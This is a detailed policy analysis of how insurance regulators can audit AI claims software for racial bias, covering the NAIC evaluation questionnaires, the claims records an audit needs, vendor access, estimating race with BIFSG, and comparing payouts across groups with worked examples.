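The insurers' case against new rules is reasonable but incomplete. An insurer that underpays a claim breaks the policy and probably state law, whether an adjuster or a model set the figure. Insurance departments can already examine claims files. Separate AI rules could duplicate these duties, vary from state to state and go out of date as the technology changes. The regulators behind the model bulletin accept much of this argument, since they based the bulletin on existing statutes.

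Connecticut health insurers have made a similar argument. In InsuranceNewsNet's *CT senator wants to restrict insurance companies from using AI*, Susan Halpin of the Connecticut Association of Health Plans says that people make the critical decisions and that insurers already answer to the state's unfair practices act, its discrimination rules and the 2024 bulletin. Property and auto insurers could say the same about their adjusters.

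A ban on discrimination works only if someone can detect a breach. A claimant sees one estimate and has nothing to compare it with. Insurers generally do not record race, so even an honest manager may not know that a gap exists. Huskey's lawyers had to rely on a 2021 survey to show a disparity, and in February 2024 the court still did not know whether the tools they blamed existed. If a law punishes discrimination but does not require testing, a cautious lawyer might advise an insurer not to test.

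Human review does not solve the problem either, because an adjuster who approves one plausible figure at a time will not notice a pattern.

Some insurers might also prefer clearer rules. Cole and colleagues report that home insurers not using AI said one reason was that they were waiting for regulatory guidance. Cole and colleagues propose that future bulletins include measurable benchmarks and that insurers add a supplement on AI to their annual statements, so that regulators can follow changes from year to year. An annual statement could show, for example, that an insurer replaced its photo model in March, but not whether payments in poorer areas fell in April.

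Existing law is probably sufficient to deal with a biased valuation once an examiner has proved it, but it does much less to help examiners find one, particularly for home claims. None of the US rules in the table that are now in force requires an insurer to run a specified numerical test on the software that values a damaged roof.

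## What an examiner asks the insurer for

Because no test is required, an examiner has to start with what the company can tell and show her. The NAIC's supplement works well for finding out which models a claims department uses and who is responsible for them. It is much less useful for learning what a model does with a photograph, so she also needs the claim records.

### The supplement and its pilot

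The supplement consists of four questionnaires, Exhibits A to D. Regulators do not have to use it. Until 2026 it was called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that the working group changed the name to reduce confusion about the tool's purpose, and that the supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (Hilton, 2025) quotes Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, calling it part of a process to "better understand what it is that companies are doing".

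Twelve states began testing the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Florida took part even though it has not adopted the model bulletin. Some states added the questions to an examination they had already planned, others sent them as a separate questionnaire, and each state could change or add questions. NAIC (2026) minutes show that regulators expected to concentrate on insurers based in their own states and to rely on their examination powers to keep the answers confidential. Mondaq's legal commentary *What To Do If You Receive A NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* described the pilot as partly "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could influence what examiners look at later.

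The pilot tested version 4.0. Version 5.0 went out for public comment in September, and the working group planned to revise it twice before considering version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting in November. It is not clear whether members adopted it there, so an examiner should check which version her department uses.

### Counting the models in a claims department

In Exhibit A of version 5.0, the insurer counts its AI systems in each part of the business. The parts that matter most for claims are claims handling, fraud, catastrophe triage and customer service. For each part, the insurer also counts the models with a direct consumer impact and those with a material financial impact. Version 5.0 divides these counts into generalized linear models, generative or agentic models, and everything else. It also adds an explicit request for a model inventory listing each model's name,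 use, risk level and effect on consumers.

An insurer can answer accurately and still leave out the tool the examiner is looking for. If it classifies its photo software as support, the software appears in the total number of systems but not among the models with a direct consumer impact. An insurer could also leave a fraud model out of the direct-impact group. The definition of direct impact covers output that could create "final consumer outcomes", and the insurer might argue that sending a claim to an investigator is not final.

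The materiality threshold can also hide underpaid claims. The NAIC defines materiality as the dollar amount that would influence an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position. Suppose an insurer underpays 2,000 of its 40,000 car claims a year by $120 each, or $240,000 in total. If it pays $160 million a year on car claims, the underpayment is 0.15% of that, far too little to affect its solvency. The loss still matters to the 2,000 drivers, especially if most of them live in the same neighbourhoods.

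The examiner can deal with both problems because regulators may set their own threshold and tailor the questions. For a claims audit, she should drop the threshold and ask for every model whose output reaches an adjuster, an investigator or a claimant before the insurer pays.

### The AI program and the high-risk models

Exhibit B covers the insurer's overall program for managing AI. The insurer can answer in prose or fill in a checklist. Version 5.0 adds a checklist column for the document and page number that support each answer. The most useful question for claims is about models with a direct consumer impact. The insurer has to explain whether a person is in the loop, how it finds and fixes errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. If 100 adjusters used to handle 40,000 claims a year and 60 do so now, each handles about 667 claims instead of 400, which makes it harder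 to believe that they check every estimate.

None of these answers can show whether the software relies on a contextual cue. An insurer could have an exemplary program, with board reports and annual training, and still run software that lowers estimates on run-down streets. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators in August that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice. He suggested asking for an example in which a person challenged a result and changed it. He also said that a monitoring dashboard that never leads to action is weak evidence.

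Exhibit C is more specific. For each high-risk model, the insurer gives the version number, who built it, whether the insurer can modify it, its known limitations, how the insurer tested it and when it last did so. Some of these answers would be directly useful:

- A limitation such as "not validated on cars more than 15 years old" would show that the model may be unreliable for people who drive them.
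- A last test in June on a model that the vendor updated in September would mean that nobody has tested the version now in use.
- An admission that the insurer cannot modify the model would mean that a correction depends on the vendor.

The exhibit also requires insurers to discuss whether they test for unfair discrimination, but not to supply the numbers. A company that compared only men and women could truthfully report that it tested its model and found no unfair discrimination. So the examiner should ask for the test file and check which groups the insurer compared, how it identified them, how many claims it used and whether it compared estimates or final payments.

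The insurer also sets the criteria for which models are high-risk. If its photo tool is missing from Exhibit C, an examiner can best spot the omission by checking the inventory from Exhibit A.

### Declared data and undeclared cues

Exhibit D lists 25 types of data. The insurer marks those it used to develop its models, explains how each model uses them and names any outside supplier. The list includes image and video analysis, facial or body analysis, voice analysis, geocoding, income and neighbourhood demographics. It works when the insurer knows that it is using a sensitive kind of data:

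| What the claims software does | Likely answer in Exhibit D | Does the answer reveal the cue? |
|---|---|---|
| Compares a claimant's face with those of earlier claimants | Facial or body analysis | Yes |
| Scores a caller's tone for signs of lying | Voice analysis | Yes |
| Adjusts car values with neighbourhood income data | Geo-demographics, income | Yes |
| Blends a photo estimate with average past payments in the ZIP code | Image analysis, geocoding, loss experience | Partly, because it shows the inputs but may not show the blending |
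| Estimates a dent from the whole photo, including the street | Image analysis | No |
| Summarises what the claimant wrote | No specific row | No |

The fifth row is the hardest case. The insurer can truthfully write "image analysis, used to identify damaged parts" without knowing whether the software also uses the driveway in the photo. An insurer that bought a general vision-language model may also not know what pictures the developer trained it on.

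The last row covers a gap in Exhibit D, which has an entry for voice analysis but none for claimants' written statements or call transcripts. The omission matters because language models judge people differently by dialect. The examiner could add both under the exhibit's final entry, which is for other data that the regulator specifies, along with adjusters' notes and the location and phone model stored in a photo file.

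An examiner can find out what a photo model could have used by picking ten claims and asking for the exact image files the model received. If the files show only a bumper, the street where the car was photographed cannot have influenced that model's estimate, except through a reflection in the paint. If they show the street, the model could have used it, but the examiner still has to test whether it affected the estimate.

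### Objections from insurers

Trade groups have criticised the project from the start. Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that regulators were committed to the pilot in December 2025 despite heavy industry criticism.

The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) sent the most detailed response in July 2026. Its members do not handle car or roof claims, but the same exhibits apply to all lines of insurance. Version 5.0, which came out about six weeks later, accepted some of its requests:

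| What ACLI requested | What version 5.0 does |
|---|---|
| Exclude generalized linear models | Includes them and counts them separately |
| Drop Exhibit D, or limit it to high-risk systems | Keeps it, and tells regulators they may tailor the list |
| Allow one submission to serve several states | Lets regulators accept an earlier submission that is still current |
| Remove legal compliance and producer services from Exhibit A | Removes both |
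| Limit "consumer impact" to direct, adverse effects | Keeps the broad term and adds a definition of direct impact that includes settlement decisions |
| Clarify confidentiality | Tells regulators to cite the confidentiality laws that protect the answers |

The dispute about generalized linear models matters most for claims. ACLI argued that these models are transparent and that regulators already understand them. It cited an analysis by EIOPA, the European supervisor, which found that their risks come mainly from governance and business practices. That may be right, but a simple model that uses ZIP code can repeat old underpayments just as a neural network can. Its transparency makes the problem easier to find if the insurer has to disclose the model, which insurers did not have to do in the 2023 home survey. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported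 in September that the NAIC was broadening its AI evaluation pilot.

ACLI is also partly right that Exhibit D is burdensome and of limited regulatory value. In a claims audit, an examiner learns less from a long list of data types than from ten image files. But removing the exhibit would remove the question most likely to uncover facial analysis or purchased income data. A shorter list for each line of business, with a row for text, would be better.

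### The records a claims audit needs

The supplement tells the examiner which models exist. To find out whether they pay some people less, she needs a file with one row for each claim and a history of every amount the insurer considered. She should ask for:

- **Model versions.** The name and version of each model that handled the claim, with the dates when each version went live.
- **Prompts and settings.** The instructions given to any language model, with earlier wordings, and a log of the records that any agent opened.
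- **Photos and statements.** The files as the claimant sent them and as the model received them, including call recordings and transcripts.
- **First estimates.** The software's figure before anyone changed it.
- **Overrides.** Every later change, with the time, the reason and whether a person or a rule made it.
- **Final payments.** The amount and date, including claims that the insurer denied or the claimant abandoned.
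- **Fraud referrals.** The score of every claim, whether investigators looked at it, what they found and how long it took.
- **Disputes.** Complaints, competing estimates, appraisals, extra payments and repair invoices.
- **Names and addresses.** She will need them to estimate claimants' race.

The first estimate is the easiest item to overlook, because an insurer's payment system may keep only the final figure. Suppose the software values 1,000 claims from poorer areas and underestimates 200 of them by $300 each. The average shortfall is 200 × 300 ÷ 1,000 = $60. If half of those 200 claimants complain and get the full amount, the average shortfall in final payments falls to $30. An examiner who saw only final payments would underestimate the software's error by half and would not know that 100 claimants had to complain to get the full amount.

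Override records help an examiner judge whether adjusters actually review the software's estimates. If adjusters changed only 12 of 40,000 estimates last year, either the software was very accurate or hardly anyone was checking it. Repair invoices can show which is true. If body shops later asked for more money on 9,000 of those cars, the software was not that accurate.

An examiner needs more than version numbers for language models and agents. Imsirovic told regulators that such a system includes its prompt, the information it retrieves, its memory and its permissions, as well as the model. He cited tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which a model performed 59% better on simulated cyberattacks after testers gave it ten times as much computing budget, with no retraining. An insurer could similarly change how its claims agent behaves without changing the model. Adding one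 sentence to the prompt, such as an instruction to note anything suspicious, might affect whose claims the agent delays.

The reasons insurers give in fraud records may be vague. According to NAIC's *Exposure Document Index*, insurers reporting fraud to the states often choose "Other" because the list of 61 fraud schemes is so long, and regulators have proposed cutting it to 30. The examiner should ask for the score and the features that raised it, as well as the category. Complaints may also be harder to interpret. According to minutes published by NAIC (2026), Miguel Romero of the NAIC told its technology committee in August that state regulators had heard about the growing use of AI to write consumer complaints, which can obscure the underlying problem.

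An insurer can reasonably object to the volume of photos. At 12 photos per claim and three megabytes per photo, 40,000 claims produce about 1.4 terabytes. The examiner can ask for the table of amounts for every claim, which is small, and for the photos from a random sample of perhaps 1,000 claims. She should choose the sample herself. She should also tell the insurer at the outset to stop deleting records, since a vendor may replace a model version long before the examination ends.

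### Vendors and trade secrets

Outside vendors build most of the tools that estimate losses from images, so the insurer may not have many of these records. Its contract may provide only a dollar figure and a list of parts, without access to earlier model versions or the right to test them. Imsirovic said that testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain from vendors than other controls. If the vendor changes the model without notice, the insurer's claims handling can change without any change to its paperwork.

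An examiner can find out whether estimates depend on the background of a photo by submitting photos to the version of the model that the insurer uses and checking the estimates it returns. She does not need the source code or the model's internal numbers. Vendors have a legitimate interest in controlling who sees their models, since a rival could copy them, but that is a weak reason to refuse this test. The examiner could run it through the insurer's own account or on the vendor's premises, and the department's confidentiality rules would protect the results.

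The model bulletin already calls for insurers to negotiate audit rights and vendors' cooperation with regulators. An existing contract may include neither, and the department mainly has power over the insurers it licenses. The examiner can still hold the insurer responsible for the payments, because unfair practices laws apply regardless of who built the software. If the insurer cannot explain an estimate, the examiner can compare it with the repair invoice.

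Insurers that rely on the same vendor may also share an error that none of them can detect alone. If ten insurers each have 60 claims on old cars valued by the same software, each has too few to notice a modest error, but the 600 claims together might reveal it. States that share examination results could combine the claims, but only if they record the vendor and software version in the same way.

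The NAIC is working on a framework that would give regulators direct access to vendors. Its first draft, from December 2025, would have required data and model providers to register with state insurance departments, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *NAIC Report* (2025). Silverstein's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reports that by March the working group was considering comments that could limit when providers must register.

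A revised draft had drawn 11 comment letters by August. Commenters objected that vendors would have to certify compliance they could not control, and that some states might protect vendors' filings less well than others. They also questioned whether registration would be voluntary if insurers could not use unregistered models, asked for an objective definition of a material change, and said the draft overlapped with existing state filings. The objection about certification is reasonable, because a vendor cannot know how every insurer will use its tool, but a vendor could still certify what it tested and which version it supplied.

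The working group had hoped to finish in time for the fall meeting, but on November 16 it released another version, with comments due by December 30. This version covers only pricing and underwriting models for property and casualty insurance, so a company whose software estimates repair costs from claimants' photos would fall outside it unless it also sold such models. Even then, registration would not necessarily give an examiner records of how the claims tool behaved. Extending the framework to claims would help most if it required vendors to keep old versions of their software, announce updates and let regulators submit test photos.

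### New York City's audit law

New York City has tried an audit rule that leaves much of the judgment to companies. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

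Few employers appeared to comply with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires them to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An insurer has similar discretion when it classifies its photo software as support for human adjusters.

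The published audits were also unrepresentative. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. An employer with a worse result had a reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law did not cover it.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

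An insurance examiner can demand the inventory, the contract and the claims file, whereas the city's job applicants can see only what employers choose to post. But she could still repeat the city department's mistake by accepting an insurer's description of its own tools. A quick check is to take 50 paid claims, list every piece of software that left a trace in their files, and compare that list with Exhibit A.

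## Estimating race when the claims file does not record it

Insurers generally don't record race, so an examiner can have every estimate and payment in a claims file and still be unable to compare Black claimants with white ones. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) attribute this to legal bans on collecting race, customers' reluctance to disclose it, and worries about how companies would use it. Mortgage lenders, by contrast, must report applicants' race to the federal government, which lets researchers look for discrimination in lending. In a 2020 letter to the NAIC, the Consumer Federation of America complained that insurers had resisted comparable data collection.

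The examiner can ask claimants for their race, have a third party match them to records that already state their race, or estimate it from their names and addresses.

### Asking claimants or matching records

California already requires home and car insurers to invite each new policyholder to state their race or national origin on a separate, voluntary form (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 10 § 2646.6*). Insurers may not use the answers for underwriting or rating. The rule requires them to report the answers by ZIP code, so an examiner would have to find out whether a company can still link individual forms to claims. The examiner would also have no answers from people who left the form blank, or from drivers who claim against another person's policy.

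She could instead survey past claimants. Huskey's lawyers had to ask State Farm customers to remember how the company treated them, but an examiner already has the payments and needs to ask only about race. People with a grievance may be more likely to reply, however. Suppose an insurer underpaid 300 of 1,000 Black claimants by $400 each, an average shortfall of $120 across all 1,000. If half of the underpaid claimants reply but only a quarter of the others do, the average shortfall among the 325 who reply is $185. The examiner can detect this by checking whether the people who replied received less for similar damage than those who didn't.

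An examiner can obtain claimants' self-reported race without surveying them by matching claims to existing records. The insurer sends names, addresses and a random number for each claim to a trusted third party, which looks the people up in a source where they have stated their race, such as North Carolina's voter register. The third party returns only the random numbers and races to the examiner, who uses the numbers to link race to payments. This way, the insurer doesn't see anyone's race and the third party doesn't see what anyone was paid. But many states don't ask voters their race, and claimants who aren't registered to vote can't be matched through a voter register.

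### How BIFSG works

When race is not recorded, regulators have often estimated it. CFPB (2014) describes how the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used surnames and addresses to estimate borrowers' race in its lending investigations, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) adds first names. Washington, DC's insurance department (DISB) used BIFSG to study car insurance premiums, as its *Report on Market Conduct Examination* explains.

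A 2023 draft rule from the Colorado Division of Insurance named BIFSG as the method for testing life insurers' models, but the division has not adopted a testing rule. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the state confirmed in June 2026 that life, auto and health insurers don't have to describe quantitative tests in their annual reports until it adopts such a rule.

For a person with surname *s*, first name *f* and home area *g*, the probability of belonging to race *r* is:

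P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all races)

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to race r, and the Census Bureau publishes it for common surnames. P(f | r) is the share of people of race r who have first name f, usually taken from mortgage records. P(g | r) is the share of all people of race r who live in area g, which is easily confused with the share of the area's residents who belong to race r.

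A simplified case uses only the surname and the census tract, an area of a few thousand people. Suppose 50% of people with the driver's surname are Black, 45% are white and 5% belong to another group. Suppose also that a Black person is three times as likely as anyone else to live in her tract. Multiplying the Black share by three and leaving the others unchanged gives 1.50, 0.45 and 0.05, which add up to 2.00. Dividing each by 2.00 gives a probability of 0.75 that she is Black, 0.225 that she is white and 0.025 that she belongs to another group.

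If she moved to a tract where white people were three times as likely to live as anyone else, the products would be 0.50, 1.35 and 0.05, and the estimated probability that she is Black would fall to 26%, even though her race and name had not changed.

First names help estimate race because Black and white Americans often share surnames but share first names less often, as *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) notes. If the driver's first name is twice as common among white people as in the other groups, the estimate for her original address drops from 75% to 61%.

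Multiplying the terms is valid only if surname, first name and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This is never quite true, because relatives who share a surname often live near one another. The assumption is less accurate for broad racial categories. For example, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. Even so, the probabilities are usually well calibrated, meaning that among people with a 90% probability of being Hispanic, about 90% say they are.

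### How often the labels are right

Many audits turn the probabilities into labels by assigning each person to the most likely group. Xin and colleagues checked such labels against the race that 1.85 million licensed drivers had stated when they registered to vote in North Carolina. Their counts allow two measures of accuracy:

| Group | People with this label who reported this race | People who reported this race and got this label |
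|---|---|---|
| White | 86% | 91% |
| Black | 74% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 74% | 79% |
| Asian | 67% | 57% |
| Other | 20% | 13% |

An audit report that describes BIFSG as "74% accurate" for Black claimants may be using the first measure, which doesn't show that the method labelled nearly a third of Black voters white.

When Dorothy Andrews of the NAIC put her own name and ZIP code through the method, it gave a 78.5% probability that she was white. In her slides, *A Summary of Research Sponsored by the Society of Actuaries* (2024), she remarked that there was "no way" it would have classified her as Black. She also warned that the method overstates the probability that non-white people are white, and that this affects Black people with high incomes and more education. Other research has found accuracy is poor for small groups (*A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*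 (2023)) and lower for younger people (*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024)).

### What wrong labels do to a gap

Suppose an insurer pays white claimants $5,000 on average and Black claimants $4,000 for equivalent losses, and that everyone belongs to one of these two groups. Of the people the examiner labels Black, 75% are Black. Of those she labels white, 95% are white. The average payments she sees are:

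- labelled Black: 0.75 × 4,000 + 0.25 × 5,000 = $4,250
- labelled white: 0.95 × 5,000 + 0.05 × 4,000 = $4,950

The true gap is $1,000, but she finds $700. With two groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by a factor equal to the sum of the two accuracy rates minus one, here 0.75 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.70. She could therefore divide $700 by 0.70 to recover the $1,000.

This works only if, within each race, the errors are unrelated to payouts. The Black claimants she wrongly labels white must receive $4,000 on average, like other Black claimants, and the white claimants she wrongly labels Black must receive $5,000.

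In a claims audit, errors in the race labels produced by Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) are likely to be related to the claim estimate, because BIFSG uses the address and the examiner is testing whether the software reacts to the neighbourhood. A Black driver in a mostly white area is more likely to be mislabelled than one in a mostly Black area, and her photos are less likely to show a street that lowers the estimate.

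Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white claimants each have $1,000 of damage. Of these, 700 Black claimants and 200 white claimants live in Northside, and the rest live in Southside. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the examiner has no names and labels everyone in Northside Black and everyone in Southside white.

If the software underpays everyone in Northside by $100, Black claimants receive $930 on average and white claimants $980, a gap of $50. But the examiner's labels only separate the two neighbourhoods, so she finds a gap of $100. Her labels are right for 78% of Northside and 73% of Southside, so if she tried to correct for the errors, she would divide $100 by 0.505 and report $198, about four times the true gap.

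She could skip the labels and use the probabilities as weights, counting each Northside payment as 78% Black and 22% white. That gives the correct $50. But weights do badly if the software instead reacts to skin tone in the photos and underpays every Black claimant by $100, wherever they live:

| What lowers the estimate | True gap | Gap using labels | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbourhood | $50 | $100 | $50 |
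| The claimant's skin tone | $100 | $51 | $25 |

The examiner doesn't know in advance which row applies. McCartan and colleagues show that weights give the right answer only when race has no further connection with the outcome after accounting for the information used to estimate race, such as names and addresses. They add that this can hold for an algorithm if the race estimate includes everything the algorithm uses. Claims software that receives photos or recorded statements uses much more than names and addresses. If the software treats Black claimants worse in every neighbourhood, weights will understate the gap.

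### The North Carolina experiment

Xin and colleagues found the first kind of error in real data. They assigned each North Carolina voter the average premium that insurers charged a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code. The standard driver always had a 2017 Honda Accord, a clean record and good credit, so race could be linked to the premium only through ZIP code, age and sex, much as in the Northside example.

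Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when the researchers used the race that people reported, and $3.42 higher when they used BIFSG labels, which overstated the gap by 29%. The researchers calculated that if the labelling errors had been unrelated to premiums within each race, they would have shrunk the gap to $1.71. Controlling for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment reduced the gap to $1.74 with reported race and $2.27 with BIFSG labels. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the labels slightly understated the gaps before the researchers added controls.

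A second test found that labelling errors varied with the racial make-up of ZIP codes. The errors were still related to premiums after the researchers accounted for that make-up and for local economic conditions. The experiment is a limited guide to claims because it used average advertised premiums, not actual payouts, but it does show that an examiner can't assume BIFSG gives conservative estimates.

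### Correcting the estimate

Xin and colleagues point to researchers who add local or economic information to the estimate, but they do not propose their own correction. For example, *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) describes models that learn from context specific to the outcome under study. Xin and colleagues also suggest using trusted third parties and treating results from estimated race as a diagnostic rather than a definitive measure of discrimination.

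McCartan and colleagues offer a correction that suits the neighbourhood problem better. It compares people who live in the same place but whose surnames make them more or less likely to be Black. Suppose that in one tract, claimants with one set of surnames have an 80% probability of being Black and receive $920 on average, while those with another set have a 30% probability and receive $970. If *b* and *w* are the average payments to Black and white claimants in the tract, then:

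- 0.8b + 0.2w = 920
- 0.3b + 0.7w = 970

The solution is b = $900 and w = $1,000, a gap of $100. Everyone in the comparison lives in the same tract, so differences between neighbourhoods can't produce this gap. The full method combines many tracts and surnames, and includes differences between places in the overall gap.

McCartan and colleagues tested their method on party registration in North Carolina, where the true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The usual weights produced an estimate of 24.1 points, and the corrected method produced 48.5. The published method works with categories, so an examiner would need to sort payments into bands or use an extension that handles dollar amounts.

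The method assumes that a surname affects the payment only through race. An examiner should check whether the claims model receives the claimant's name. If it does, the name itself may affect the payment, and the correction could count that effect as a difference between races. The assumption can also fail for groups that the census combines. Indian and Vietnamese surnames both fall under "Asian," but the two groups may have different experiences with insurers.

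The most useful safeguard is probably a small survey alongside the estimate. If a few hundred claimants state their race, the examiner can measure how often BIFSG mislabels this insurer's customers, and whether the claimants it mislabels receive different payments from others of the same race. She can then report a range if the methods give different results.

### What names and addresses cannot reveal

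BIFSG estimates only race and ethnicity, and it identifies some groups poorly. DISB left American Indian, multiracial and "other" drivers out of its charts because they made up less than 1% of its data. That figure is weak evidence of how many such drivers there were, since the method rarely gives anyone those labels.

No comparable table exists for disability or sexual orientation, because neither correlates closely enough with surname and census tract. Some names suggest a religion, but guessing from them would be unreliable and would miss most converts. Insurers usually know a customer's sex and age from the policy.

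To find out whether the phone system treats people who stammer fairly, an examiner has to ask claimants about their disabilities or test the system with matched recordings. Claims files sometimes indicate a disability, for example when a damaged car has hand controls. But claimants whose files mention no disability may still have one, so they would make a poor comparison group.

### Objections to estimating race

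Insurers objected to collecting data on race long before anyone proposed estimating it for AI audits. Insurance Journal (2002) reported that when California changed its rules on the race form, an industry representative called the questions an invasion of privacy with "absolutely no relevance to insurers". Race should have no bearing on what an insurer owes for a roof, but an examiner can't check whether it does without some information about race.

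Estimating race avoids having to ask claimants, but it assigns them a race without their consent, and sometimes the wrong one. An examiner needs only group averages, so she can limit the harm by keeping the estimates from the insurer, separating them from names once she has calculated them, and deleting them after the examination. In the DC study, the auditing firm ORCAA, working for DISB, used the same method to estimate race for every insurer's customers, so the insurers didn't have to do it themselves.

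A stronger legal objection is that an insurer making the estimates creates a record of its customers' probable race, which someone could feed into a claims model or a plaintiff could demand in a lawsuit. Regulators can reduce the first risk by barring staff who build or run claims models from seeing the record. New York has told insurers that they may infer protected traits with "accepted statistical methodologies" when they test pricing and underwriting, and that it doesn't expect them to collect more data for those tests.

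Critics also question whether estimated race is reliable enough to justify penalties. After the CFPB used it in cases against car lenders, including a 2013 case in which Ally Bank had to pay borrowers $80 million, Republican staff of a House committee called the approach "junk science". The insurers' trade association NAMIC said the DC study had a "flawed methodology". The critics are right that estimated race can't prove that an insurer underpaid a particular Black claimant, but an examiner can use it to decide which claims to investigate, and then use repair invoices to establish what the insurer owed on each one.

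## Comparing what different groups are paid

Once an examiner knows or has estimated claimants' race, she can compare how the insurer treated each group. She chooses an outcome to compare, finds a measure of the true loss that did not come from the insurer's software, and decides which differences between claims to adjust for. Then she tests whether the remaining gap could be due to chance and judges whether it is large enough to matter.

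An examiner should write down which outcomes and groups she will compare before she sees any results. If she compares Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants with white claimants on six outcomes, she runs 18 tests. Even if the insurer treats everyone alike, a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test makes the chance of at least one false alarm 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%. The real figure would be somewhat lower because the outcomes overlap. An insurer that ran the same tests could report only the favorable results.

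### Choosing an outcome

| Outcome | What a gap can reveal | What can mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | How the software valued the damage | Some claimants get more later |
| Final payment | What claimants received in the end | Persistent claimants get more |
| Denial | Who got nothing | Some policies really had lapsed |
| Fraud referral | Whom the insurer doubted | Some referrals catch fraud |
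| Days to pay | Who waited | Bigger losses take longer to settle |
| Later supplements | How often the first figure was too low | Some people never ask for more |

The first estimate is the best outcome for judging the software, and the final payment is the best for judging what claimants lost. A regulator should compare both across groups using the amounts before the deductible, because deductibles change the share of a repair that drivers receive. If the insurer correctly values two $5,000 repairs, a driver with a $500 deductible receives 90% of the cost and a driver with a $1,000 deductible receives 80%.

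An audit that looks only at paid claims can miss the worst outcomes. If an insurer pays 96 of 100 valid claims in full and wrongly denies the other four, the paid claims average 100% of repair cost, but the group as a whole averages 96%. An auditor should therefore count a wrongly denied claim as a payment of zero. For fraud referrals, the auditor should compare the share of each group's claims that the insurer referred and investigators then cleared, because those people waited unnecessarily.

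Supplements, the extra payments an insurer makes when a repair turns out to cost more than the estimate, are the hardest to interpret. A high rate among Black claimants could mean that their first estimates were worse. A low rate could mean that their estimates were better, or that fewer of them knew they could ask for a supplement. The supplement rate is informative only when considered with the first estimate and the cost of the repair.

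### Finding out what the loss really cost

Repair invoices are the most practical benchmark because the insurer already has many of them and body shops write them after taking the cars apart. Dividing the first estimate by the invoice gives a ratio that an auditor can compare across repairs of different sizes, such as a $900 bumper and a $9,000 front end. Totaled cars have no repair invoice, so the auditor would need prices of similar cars from listings she picked herself.

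People who give up on repairs leave no invoice, and these gaps can make equal treatment look unequal. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white claimants each have $5,000 of damage, and the software treats the two groups identically. In each group, it estimates the full $5,000 for 700 people and $4,000 for the other 300, so the true average shortfall is $300. But half of the underestimated Black claimants cannot cover the missing $1,000, so they keep the cheque and don't repair the car. Only a tenth of the underestimated white claimants do the same.

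| | Black claimants | White claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated claims | 300 | 300 |
| Underestimated claims with an invoice | 150 | 270 |
| All claims with an invoice | 850 | 970 |
| Average shortfall in the invoices | $176 | $278 |
| True average shortfall | $300 | $300 |

An examiner who relied on the invoices would conclude that the insurer underpays white claimants by a larger amount. Before trusting the invoices, she should check what share of paid claims in each group has no invoice. If the shares differ much, she cannot interpret the comparison until she learns something about the claims without invoices.

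A mechanic may also cut the repair to fit the offer, as when a shop with $4,500 to spend on a $5,000 job straightens a part that it should have replaced. The invoice is then $4,500, which makes the estimate look accurate. An auditor can easily check for this by counting invoices that match the first estimate to the dollar. If 30% of Black claimants' invoices match exactly and only 15% of white claimants' do, shops may be cutting back more of the Black claimants' repairs. But shops in an insurer's own repair network may match because they bill from its estimate, so the auditor should check them separately.

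Insurers have a fair complaint that some shops overcharge. If shops near Black claimants' homes padded their bills, the ratio of estimate to invoice would be lower for Black claimants even if the software valued every car correctly.

Re-inspection deals with padded bills and trimmed repairs. An independent appraiser inspects the damage and prices the work without knowing the claimant's race or the insurer's figure. This has to happen before the repair, so it suits new claims better than old ones, and it is expensive. If ratios of estimate to true cost vary with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an auditor would need about 600 re-inspections in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gap. A smaller random sample is still useful for checking whether invoices are reliable, especially if it includes people who say they do not plan to repair.

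An appraisal award, the figure that two appraisers or an umpire settle on after a dispute, comes from people with no stake in the software. But awards exist only for claimants who disputed the insurer's estimate, and they are probably not typical. Awards can show how far off the estimates were in disputed claims, but not how often the insurer underestimates other claims.

### Controls that hide the bias

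A fair comparison between groups usually requires adjusting for differences in their claims. Analysts do this with a regression, which estimates how payments vary with one factor while holding the others constant, but the choice of factors can hide a real gap.

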